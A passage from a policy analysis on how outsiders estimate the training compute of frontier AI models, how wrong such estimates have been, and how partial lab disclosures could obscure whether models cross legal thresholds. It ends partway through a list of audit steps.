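The benchmark also lowers the upper limit on how much compute a given number of chip-hours could have delivered. At the peak rate, Meta's hours allow up to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but at Nvidia's measured speed they allow about 22 trillion tokens, or 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This second upper limit is less certain, because Meta might have had faster software than Nvidia. It also depends on the chip-hour figure being accurate, and outsiders have no source for that figure except Meta.

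## Estimating without the main figures, and how wrong the estimates have been

Meta published its chip-hours, so outsiders can at least test them. The developers of most leading models publish neither the model's size nor its chip-hours, so outsiders have to infer the total compute, mostly from the model's test scores, the data centre where it was trained, the developer's spending, or the price and speed of the finished model.

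### Benchmark scores

Models that took more compute to train tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI uses this link when a developer discloses too little for a direct calculation:

1. Collect the benchmark scores of models with known training compute, such as Llama 3 and Nemotron-4.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute.
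3. Find the point on each curve that matches the closed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the results from all the benchmarks.

The curves flatten near the top of the scale, which makes the method unreliable for very high scores. If a curve passes through 50% at 10^24 FLOP and 70% at 10^25, the standard formula for such curves gives an estimate of 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP for a score of 80%. One more percentage point raises the estimate by 19% at a score of 80%, and by 89% at a score of 95%.

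To test the method, Epoch AI hid the known total for one model, or for the whole Llama 3 family, and estimated it from the others. These tests produced the average error of 2.2 mentioned earlier:

| Model | Hidden with it | True total (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Rest of the family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| DeepSeek-V2 | – | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
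| Qwen2 | – | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Llama 3 70B | Rest of the family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | – | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | – | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 405B | Rest of the family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

For two of the six models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the estimate is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but the true total is below it. The two estimates for the 405B model differ by a factor of 1.8 solely because Epoch used different sets of other models to fit the curves.

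These estimates tend to be too high because algorithms improve. The curves show how much compute older models needed to reach a given score, and a newer model usually needs less. The blogger tmychow assumes in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* that developers get four times as much out of each operation every year. At that rate, curves fitted to models 18 months older than the one being estimated would give eight times the true total. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Llama 3, but it thinks closed models such as GPT-4o were probably more efficient still. It didn't use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high.

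The bias is worse for reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that this training lets developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training matches one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. Curves fitted to the older kind of model would overestimate the newer model's compute about ninefold in this case. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure that varies between benchmarks.

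The same article concludes that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, although it is better at tasks such as coding and search. An estimator who relied on scores on those tasks would rank the two models' compute in the wrong order. Epoch doesn't apply its curves to reasoning models, which is probably one reason so few recent models have an estimate.

### Clusters

The second approach is to identify the training site, work out how many chips it holds and how long the run lasted, and then do the hardware calculation with an assumed utilization.

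Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the power capacity and construction dates of large data centres. A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 73,000 of them.

That conversion is only right for H100s. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.74 million in 2025, so the power needed per H100 equivalent fell from 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1. Someone who assumed 1.4 kilowatts throughout would overestimate the number of H100 equivalents by 40% for 2023 and underestimate it by 20% for 2025.

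A company's total capacity is a poor guide to the compute used in any one run. Epoch's estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2025 is 1.19 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 842,000 to 1.72 million. At 40% utilization, that many chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in two and a half days. Estimators also need to know which chips were used to train the model and for how long, and for that they usually rely on news reports, company statements and guesswork.

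### The GPT-4.5 run

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, shows how the uncertainties multiply. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably between May and September 2024. The chip range draws on satellite images of Microsoft's data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another analyst's estimate. For each range, Epoch gave a one in ten chance that the true figure was below it and the same chance that it was above.

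The table multiplies these figures together with a utilization of 30–50%, which Epoch considers typical of large runs, and assumes 16-bit numbers. Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high values, so it differs from both by the same factor.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Chip-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
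| Utilization | 30% | 39% | 50% |
| Training compute | 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest total is nearly eight times the lowest, although no single input varies by more than a factor of 2.5. But the lowest total would require a small cluster, a short run and poor utilization, and if the three errors are unrelated, the chance of all three is about one in a thousand. The previous section's method for combining unrelated errors gives a range of 1.4 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which has an 80% chance of containing the true total.

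On these assumptions, GPT-4.5 almost certainly took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. But when Epoch AI estimated its compute from benchmark scores, it got 6.4 × 10^25, a quarter of the middle value above and well below California's threshold. Better algorithms should make benchmark estimates too high, so correcting for them could widen the gap between the two methods.

The two estimates may differ because the benchmark estimate extrapolates beyond its data. The largest model in Epoch's test took only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* notes that OpenAI emphasised fewer false statements and better emotional intelligence, which are hard to measure, so extra compute may have produced improvements that the benchmarks missed. The hardware estimate could also be too high because some of the chips were doing other work.

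The estimate could also be too low. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, OpenAI's chief system architect said that no single cluster had enough compute and that the company had to train across several. An estimate centred on one site in Arizona could miss compute used elsewhere.

Interconnects puts GPT-4.5 at about ten times the compute of GPT-4, which would be 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch's estimate for the older model. That is close to the hardware estimate, but it rests on guesses that GPT-4.5 had five times the parameters of GPT-4 and twice the data. The hardware estimate is probably more accurate because its inputs describe the run itself. However, its range of 1.4 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP covers only errors in the listed inputs, not the possibility that Epoch had the wrong cluster.

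### Spending

Sometimes the best clue is a sum of money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that converts operations into dollars. Turned round, it converts dollars into operations:

> training compute ≈ (spending ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 × peak rate × utilization

Suppose an executive truthfully says that a run cost exactly $30 million. Denain and Wu use prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and pre-training utilization of 15–35%, so $30 million could pay for anything from 5.3 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s. The EU's threshold falls within that range, so the cost alone can't show whether the run crossed it.

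It also matters what kind of cost the executive means. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run used up only $40 million in depreciation and energy. Across the models studied, cloud rental prices gave costs about twice as high as depreciation and energy. If GPT-4 was typical, dividing $40 million by a rental price would give about half the true chip-hours, and dividing $800 million would give about ten times the true number. A figure that includes salaries can also inflate the estimate, since research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total development cost of GPT-4 and three other models.

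Company accounts are harder to use than a figure for one model, because most research spending doesn't go on final training runs. Denain and Wu compared three companies:

| Company | Period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

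The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, models the companies never released, and other things. An estimator who assumed that all the money went into released models would overstate those models' compute by a factor of four to ten.

The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of many final runs. For MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02, their 90% range is $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to about 12%.

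The same reasoning gives a range for Anthropic's final training runs. By You's estimate, Anthropic spent enough in the third quarter of 2026 to buy nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP at the price and utilization assumed earlier. If half of that went on research and development, as at OpenAI in 2025, and 10–23% of that half went on final runs, those runs would total between 2.7 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That could be one very large model or several that each took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the total still isn't enough to test Sam McCandlish's statement about Claude.

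### Price and speed

Bigger models cost more to run, so an estimator can work back from a model's price to its size:

1. Subtract an assumed profit margin from the price per token to get the developer's cost.
2. Divide the cost by the price of chip time to get the chip-seconds per token.
3. Multiply by the peak rate and utilization to get the operations per token.
4. Divide by two to get the number of active parameters.

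For example, suppose a developer charges $5 to process a million tokens of input, keeps 75% as profit, and runs H100s at 40% utilization for $2 an hour each. The model would have about 445 billion active parameters. If the developer kept 50% instead, the estimate would double.

Outsiders can also use a model's speed to estimate its size. To generate each token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory. If a group of chips can read 20 terabytes a second and the active parameters take up 200 gigabytes, each user gets at most about 100 tokens a second, unless the developer uses a technique that produces several tokens per reading. High speed therefore limits how large the model can be, but low speed doesn't show that it is large, because the developer might be serving many users on few chips. According to tmychow, Epoch AI combined price and speed to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o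 and Claude Sonnet, and he extended the method to o1 and o3.

Prices also depend on demand and competition. *GPT 4.5* lists the model at 15 times GPT-4o's price for input and 10 times for output, so estimating relative size from price gives two different ratios for the same pair of models.

Calculating training compute requires the number of training tokens as well as the model's size. Without a token count, estimators often assume that the developer chose the most efficient balance of parameters and data for its compute budget, which implies a fixed number of tokens per parameter. Compute then grows with the square of the parameter count, so overestimating the parameters by 20% overestimates compute by 44%. The assumption may also be wrong, since developers often train on more tokens per parameter to get a better model that is still cheap to run.

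### Epoch AI's confidence bands

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels. Each label stands for a band that should contain the true value 90% of the time:

| Label | Band | What typically earns it | Band around an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | The developer reported the figure or all the inputs, or Epoch had to assume only a typical utilization | 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
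| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | More of the inputs are ambiguous, such as the number format | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of about 31 | Epoch had to assume plausible ranges for key inputs, such as the hardware and training time | 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the information about its hardware and training time comes from second-hand reports. Epoch estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the band for a speculative estimate runs from about 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. If that band is taken literally, the true total could be below the EU's threshold or above California's.

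The labels are too coarse for decisions about thresholds. A total that the developer reported gets the same label as one based on a guessed utilization, although Epoch says reported totals leave little room for error. Each model also gets a single label for compute, parameters and dataset size, based on whichever is most uncertain. A model with well-documented chip-hours and a dataset of unknown size could therefore get a wide band that doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its compute.

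Many models have no compute estimate at all. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had a compute figure. Ritchie found that by December 2026, half of notable models and almost all of the past year's leading ones had no compute figure. The two counts cover different sets of models, so they don't measure a trend exactly.

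Epoch AI's 2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP has a similar gap. It gives no figure for eight of the models. Epoch AI also named 22 others that it thought were below the threshold, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it.

### Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus

An estimate's error can be measured only if the true figure comes out later, which rarely happens with closed models. The best recent case is Vladimir Nesov's guess that the initial training of Claude Opus 4.x used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in an 8-bit format.

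Nesov says in his reply to backslashN that the models McCandlish put below 10^26 FLOP probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Nesov's guess was at least three times too high. The real gap would be wider, because McCandlish's figure includes the later stages of training and Nesov's does not.

Nesov's revised estimate is about a quarter of the original. Halving the number of chips accounts for one factor of two, and switching from 8-bit to 16-bit numbers accounts for the other. Changing only the number format would have lowered the estimate to 1.5 × 10^26, still above McCandlish's limit, so Nesov must have been wrong about something else as well.

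He also changed his assumptions about the model:

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Six × parameters × tokens | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

Nesov based the revised size partly on Anthropic's prices. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, which would imply a higher profit margin than he thought realistic. To make the margin fit, he lowered his assumed utilization for running the model from 60–70% to about 40%. No direct evidence supports any of these changes, and other combinations would fit McCandlish's statement equally well.

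One wrong assumption can also affect many estimates. Nesov had expected Anthropic's next large model to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP in an 8-bit format, and he now expects 1.5 × 10^27 in a 16-bit one, lower by the same factor of four. Averaging several of his earlier estimates would not have cancelled out the error.

### Other estimates and later evidence

Epoch AI's *Changelog* covers changes to its database's documentation, not revisions to individual estimates, so it doesn't supply more cases. Some of the database's figures can still be checked against each other. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, scaling up from what it knew about Grok 3 and from vague statements by xAI. It also puts the model's training compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Together, these figures imply 57% utilization in a 16-bit format, which is unusually high, or 29% in an 8-bit one. Either xAI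 made heavy use of 8-bit numbers or at least one of the estimates is off. At 40% utilization in a 16-bit format, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Another company, Inflection, said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which offers a weak check on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. By that estimate, Inflection-2.5 would have taken 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than the 1.0 × 10^25 that Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. If the newer model took at least as much compute as the older one, as Epoch assumed, then GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 20% more than Epoch's estimate. But Inflection may have trained the newer model more efficiently, and it may have had only an estimate of GPT-4's compute itself.

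Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run (a 90% range). Denain and Wu later found shares at three companies that imply multiples of 4.4 to 10, all above that range. The comparison is imperfect because the later figures cover all of a company's research and measure money, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. Still, an estimator who worked back from research spending with the old multiple would have attributed far too much of it to the final run.

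The most famous error concerns carbon emissions. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimated that a Google project to search automatically for a better model design had emitted about 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many news stories compared this with the lifetime emissions of five cars. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson and colleagues, 2021) drew on Google's own records and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

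Strubell and colleagues did the arithmetic correctly but misunderstood what Google had run. They assumed that Google had tested its designs on full-size models, when it had used small ones, and this made their estimate wrong by a factor of about 19. The rest of the error, a factor of nearly five, came from assuming less efficient chips and data centres than Google's. The mistake about model size would have affected an estimate of training compute just as much.

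The table compares these cases with the GPT-4.5 estimate:

| Quantity | Estimate | Later or better figure | Error | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.x, initial training | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Below 10^26, if McCandlish's limit applies | At least 3 times too high | Number format and amount of computing |
| GPT-4.5, from benchmarks | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | About 2.6 × 10^26, from the cluster | About 4 times too low | Unclear, perhaps because the curves went beyond their data |
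| GPT-4, from hardware and time | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | At least 2.5 × 10^25, from Inflection's comparison | At least 1.2 times too low | Ordinary uncertainty |
| Development compute, as a multiple of the final run | 1.2 to 4 | 4.4 to 10 | 2 to 5 times too low, from the middle of the range | Too few experiments assumed |
| Emissions from Google's design search | 284 tonnes | 3.2 tonnes | 88 times too high | Wrong model size and hardware |

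Only the last row compares an estimate with the developer's own figure for the same thing. In the other rows, the "better" figure is a limit or another estimate.

According to IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate Claude's training compute. The Opus and emissions cases fit that pattern, but both corrections came from a company that benefited from a lower figure. A developer has less reason to correct an estimate that makes it look good or keeps it below a legal threshold, so underestimates may be more common than the known cases suggest.

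### Do the bands hold?

If Epoch AI's bands are well calibrated, about nine in ten true values should fall inside them, but its description of the bands doesn't report a test of this. The closest test is of the benchmark method, where 90% of the errors were between factors of 1.1 and 5.0. That range is well within the factor of ten for a "likely" estimate, which suggests that the band may be wider than necessary.

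The test is too small and too easy to show that the bands are reliable. It covered six models, and if a band contained only 70% of true values, all six would still fall inside it about 12% of the time. All six were also open-weight models from 2024 with published totals. The bands matter most for closed models, which may use methods outsiders don't know about and whose totals outsiders can't check.

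A proper test would take estimates that Epoch recorded before developers disclosed the true totals, and count how often the true total fell inside the estimate's band. It would need a few dozen models, with results counted separately for each confidence label. Developers could make this possible by publishing totals for models they have retired. GPT-4 would be a good start, because many other estimates use it as a reference point and its true total would also show how much to trust them.

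## How a true but partial disclosure can mislead

Published totals would improve outsiders' estimates, but labs would still choose which totals to publish and how to describe them. By leaving things out, a lab could give readers the wrong idea of its training compute even if no one could prove any of its statements false.

### Who gains from a low or a high figure

A low compute total can keep a model outside a law and make the lab look efficient. In California, a developer that reaches the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold only has to publish a high-level transparency report, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A small company therefore gains little by staying below 10^26 FLOP. It has more to gain in the EU, where the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and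 keep the model secure. A 10^25 threshold in the United States might create a similar incentive. David Sacks warned that such a threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and give better-funded labs an advantage, EconoTimes reports.

Investors and customers give labs a reason to report high compute figures. Haim (2026), in *For Massive Models, You Need More Than Just Massive Compute*, argues that the market currently rewards companies that can build and run massive clusters, and cites Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. But a company can own a large cluster and use little of it for any one model, so it can truthfully advertise its capacity to investors while reporting a small training run to a regulator.

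### One missing quantity

Suppose a lab truthfully says that it trained a model on 50,000 H100s for 100 days. It adds that the run took less than 10^26 FLOP, but doesn't publish its utilization. At the 16-bit peak rate, the chips could have performed 4.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so the missing figure decides which side of California's threshold the model falls on:

| Average utilization | Training compute |
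|---|---|
| 35% | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 27% | 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 23% | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The run crosses the threshold if it averaged about 23.4% of the peak rate. Outsiders can't rule out a lower figure, because Beam's pre-training averaged 18%. If the lab used 8-bit numbers, the peak rate doubles and the run crosses the threshold at 11.7%.

A lab could hide the same discrepancy in a different quantity. If it published a utilization of 35% but not the length of the run, readers couldn't rule out a run of 66 days, which would also give a total just below 10^26. If it published everything about the hardware except the number of chips, a count of 33,000 would give a total just below 10^26 too.

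Low utilization may have an innocent cause, such as slow networking or frequent breakdowns. Readers can test that explanation if the lab discloses how much time it lost. The lab would have to lose 34 of the 100 days for the average to fall from 35% to 23%. Beam lost 23% of its time, and losing the same share of time here would lower the average to 27%, which would leave the model above the threshold.

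Sometimes the missing figure doesn't matter. OpenAI published the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b but not the utilization. Even if the whole run used 8-bit numbers, it would have needed about 67% utilization to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, well above the 15–55% that seems plausible for large runs. Readers can check any incomplete disclosure this way, by working out what value the missing figure would need for the claim to be false and then asking whether that value is realistic.

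No public evidence shows that a lab has withheld its utilization to hide a model above a threshold.

### Selected models and dates

Sam McCandlish's statement that "most" of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP is a real example of selective reporting, whatever the reason for it. In the first section's invented example, six models took 5 × 10^25 FLOP each and four took 10^27 each. Most of the models are below 10^26, but 93% of the compute went into the four above it. A reader who wants to know how large frontier training runs are would learn much more from the highest compute total than from a typical one.

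A lab's disclosure can also mislead if it counts each update as a separate model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training existing models and release the results under new version numbers. He guesses, for example, that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If a lab releases two large models and six versions of one small model, it can say that three quarters of its models are small, although only one of the three models it built is small.

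McCandlish had an ordinary competitive reason to be vague. A lab with the same concern could report only whether each model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, or more than 10^26. Rivals would learn little from that, and readers could see which models "most" leaves out.

Labs can choose which dates their disclosures cover, as well as which models. Anthropic's figures for how it divides its compute cover one week in July 2026. A single week could be unrepresentative if a large training run had ended the day before it began. A lab could avoid this problem by publishing figures for every week of the year. A more troubling example, though not about compute, is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI limited the outside investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May, according to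 Mission Local. The investigators disclosed the limits, so readers know what the report doesn't cover.

### Work divided into smaller totals

A lab can also keep every published figure small by reporting each stage of training separately. Suppose it releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then three updates that each add 2 × 10^25. If each announcement gives only the new compute, no published figure exceeds 6 × 10^25, but the final version took 1.2 × 10^26 in total. California's definition of a frontier model counts both the original run and later modifications, so the final version exceeds its threshold.

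The lab may not intend to hide anything. Erben and colleagues note that frequent updates, particularly OpenAI's, make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Reporting the cumulative training compute for each version would solve the problem, because nobody would have to decide whether that version was new or modified.

A run's total compute can also be split among companies and buildings. In 2026, OpenAI rented its computing capacity mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a developer split a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three suppliers, each supplier's records would show only 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that suppliers can verify compute use without revealing a developer's secrets. But to verify the total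 for a divided run, someone would have to add up the suppliers' records and know that the list of suppliers was complete.

Nothing suggests that OpenAI spreads its work to avoid scrutiny. Capacity is scarce, and OpenAI has said that no single cluster was large enough for GPT-4.5. Deliberately splitting work to stay below a threshold remains hypothetical.

Dean and Larsen worry about external compute, meaning work on chips outside the company's own accounts, and about work that the company puts in the wrong category. They think both problems can arise without explicit deception. Their example disclosure has a separate entry for serving customers in a way that also produces training data, which takes 2% of all compute. Even 2% of what Anthropic could have bought in the third quarter of 2026 is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, by the estimate used earlier. Whether such work belongs in a model's total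 depends on the counting boundary, but readers can't raise that question if the company reports all of it as serving customers.

### Costs and ratios without a base

After the academic Ethan Mollick published a piece discussing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. In the note, which Simon Willison quoted, Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. This made the current model look cheap and raised expectations for later ones, which suited both of the incentives described above. The note may have been entirely accurate. But Anthropic gave no chip-hours and didn't say whether the cost was a rental price or included staff and experiments. Even an exact cost would leave the compute uncertain by a factor of nearly five, as the previous section showed.

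California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how to state a cost properly. It would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, calculated "using the average market price of cloud compute at the start of fine-tuning" (California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Without that wording, a company that owns its chips could count only depreciation and energy, which come to about half the rental price. Fine-tuning that would cost $16 million at market prices could then appear to cost $8 million and fall outside the law.

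Capacity figures have the same weakness. OpenAI disclosed its computing capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI had to judge what the figures covered. It thinks they most likely refer to the power of the computing equipment alone, without cooling. It also thinks they probably leave out the capacity Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, but isn't sure.

A ratio can be accurate without showing how much compute a lab used. If a lab says its new model took half as much compute as its last one, the total could have fallen from 10^26 FLOP to 5 × 10^25, or from 10^27 to 5 × 10^26. Labs often have a fair reason to give only the ratio, since the total is sensitive, but outsiders can't use the ratio alone to check whether a model crossed a legal threshold.

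### Have thresholds changed what developers do?

A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut its training data by 13% and finish at 9.6 × 10^25. If it reports that total accurately, it has complied with the law and misled nobody. The developer would be misleading people if it reported that total for the model and then trained the model on the omitted data a month later without reporting the update.

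Heim and Koessler argue that compute thresholds are hard to get around because a model trained with less compute is generally less capable. The argument is good when training methods stay the same, but as methods improve, a lab gives up less capability by staying below a threshold. If Nesov's guess of a threefold gain is right, a lab could now use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that matches an older one trained with three times as much.

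If developers were trimming their runs to stay under a threshold, unusually many totals would fall just below it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) provides a baseline for testing this. It reports that between 2017 and 2023, total compute spending rose with model size, roughly in proportion, so models ten times larger received about 8 to 13 times as much in total. This implies about as many models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. If researchers had exact totals for 12 models in these two ranges, at least ten would fall in the lower range by chance only about 2% of the time.

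Current estimates are far too rough for this test, since even those Epoch labels most confident could be off by a factor of three. A couple of totals near the threshold aren't enough either. Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 20% below the EU's threshold, but its 72 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens account for that total. Inflection gave only an approximate total for Inflection-2, 10^25 FLOP, in November 2023, before the EU had agreed on its threshold.

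The other evidence is weak, and most of it suggests that thresholds have had little effect so far:

- Kumar and Manning cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. Developers clearly didn't all avoid the EU's threshold, though its duties didn't begin until that August. Kumar and Manning thought that those duties could make it less attractive to release such models.
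- Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold, which it expects would cover more of its models. A lab that had kept its models small to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that.
- The Hugging Face break-in isn't evidence that OpenAI kept its models below California's threshold. LawAI found that three of the law's four categories of reportable incident didn't apply to it, and that the fourth might not either, so the law could have missed the incident whatever the models' size.

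A developer could make deliberate trimming easier to detect by recording its planned total compute before training starts. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the EU when they commit resources to pre-training, and a regulator could compare the planned total in that notice with the final one. A lower final total wouldn't prove that the developer was avoiding the law, since the developer might have run out of money or ended training when the model stopped improving.

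### What to ask for

The table separates what has happened from what is only possible. None of the known cases proves an intention to mislead.

| Form | Known cases | Innocent explanation to rule out | Disclosure that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quantity missing | Common, but none known to hide a crossed threshold | The chips really were slow or often idle | Number format, measured utilization and lost time |
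| Selected models or dates | McCandlish's "most" and Anthropic's one-week snapshot | Newer figures are commercially sensitive | A band for every model, including internal ones, and figures for the whole year |
| Divided work | Rented and divided capacity is common, but deliberate splitting is hypothetical | No single site had enough chips, or the updates were routine | A cumulative total for each version, with chip-hours by company and site |
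| Cost or ratio without a base | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cost and OpenAI's gigawatts | The speaker was simplifying, or the total is sensitive | The total behind the ratio, or the price per chip-hour and the items in the cost |
| Total just below a threshold | Hypothetical as a response to the law | The design happened to produce that total | The planned total, the margin of error and any training after release |

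Most of these disclosures would take little effort, because the lab already has the figures. Measured utilization is the main exception, since some labs may calculate utilization from tokens and time instead of measuring it directly.

### Liability and whistleblowers

A lab that published a false compute total would take a real risk. SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties and protects whistleblowers, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Many engineers may know roughly how large a run was, and any of them could report a lie. Erben and colleagues include whistleblower protection among the ways to verify compute claims.

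These deterrents work much better against false statements than against partial ones. If a lab says only that most of its models took less than 10^26 FLOP, an engineer who knows that its strongest model took 10^27 has no false statement to report.

Even a false statement may be hard to punish if its terms are vague. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards weren't required because the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. Some safety researchers disputed OpenAI's interpretation. A lab accused of understating its compute could argue that it had used a different rule for which compute to count.

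The protections for whistleblowers have gaps too. Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law also exempts whistleblowers' reports from public records requests, which helps protect whistleblowers but means outsiders may never learn that someone has challenged a published figure. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, Mission Local reports. The state can still investigate, and its attorney general has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, but that came after OpenAI had disclosed the incident itself.

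Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by publishing compute disclosures as part of their SB 53 safety frameworks, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect the move to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and boards would want to be sure the figures were right. It would also help with partial truths, because US securities law can treat a statement as misleading if it leaves out facts that matter to investors and are needed to put it in context. A company that discloses nothing is usually safer under this rule than one that discloses only part of the truth.

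They also recommend that companies explicitly deny using external compute or misclassifying work. The equivalent for a training-compute claim could be "No other company's chips, and no training outside the stages listed here, contributed to this model." If this statement were false, an engineer would know exactly what to report.

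## Auditing a lab's compute records in confidence

An auditor could check such a denial without waiting for an engineer to come forward. The lab would open its records to her, and she would publish a conclusion and keep the details secret. The main task is what *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of everything its chips did, outsiders verify the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for it to have broken the rules.

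In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, made a version of this its first step towards slowing AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research and serving customers. Outside auditors would verify that the compute they can see is divided as claimed, and that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen's scheme, published a week later, gives the details.

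Both proposals cover a company's whole compute. An auditor who wanted to confirm the total for one model could use much the same records, in six steps:

1. List every chip the lab owned or rented while it was developing the model.
2. Get the logs of the job scheduler (the software that assigns work to chips), with the chip-hours for each job.
3. Match the jobs to models.
4. Pick some jobs at random and inspect them.
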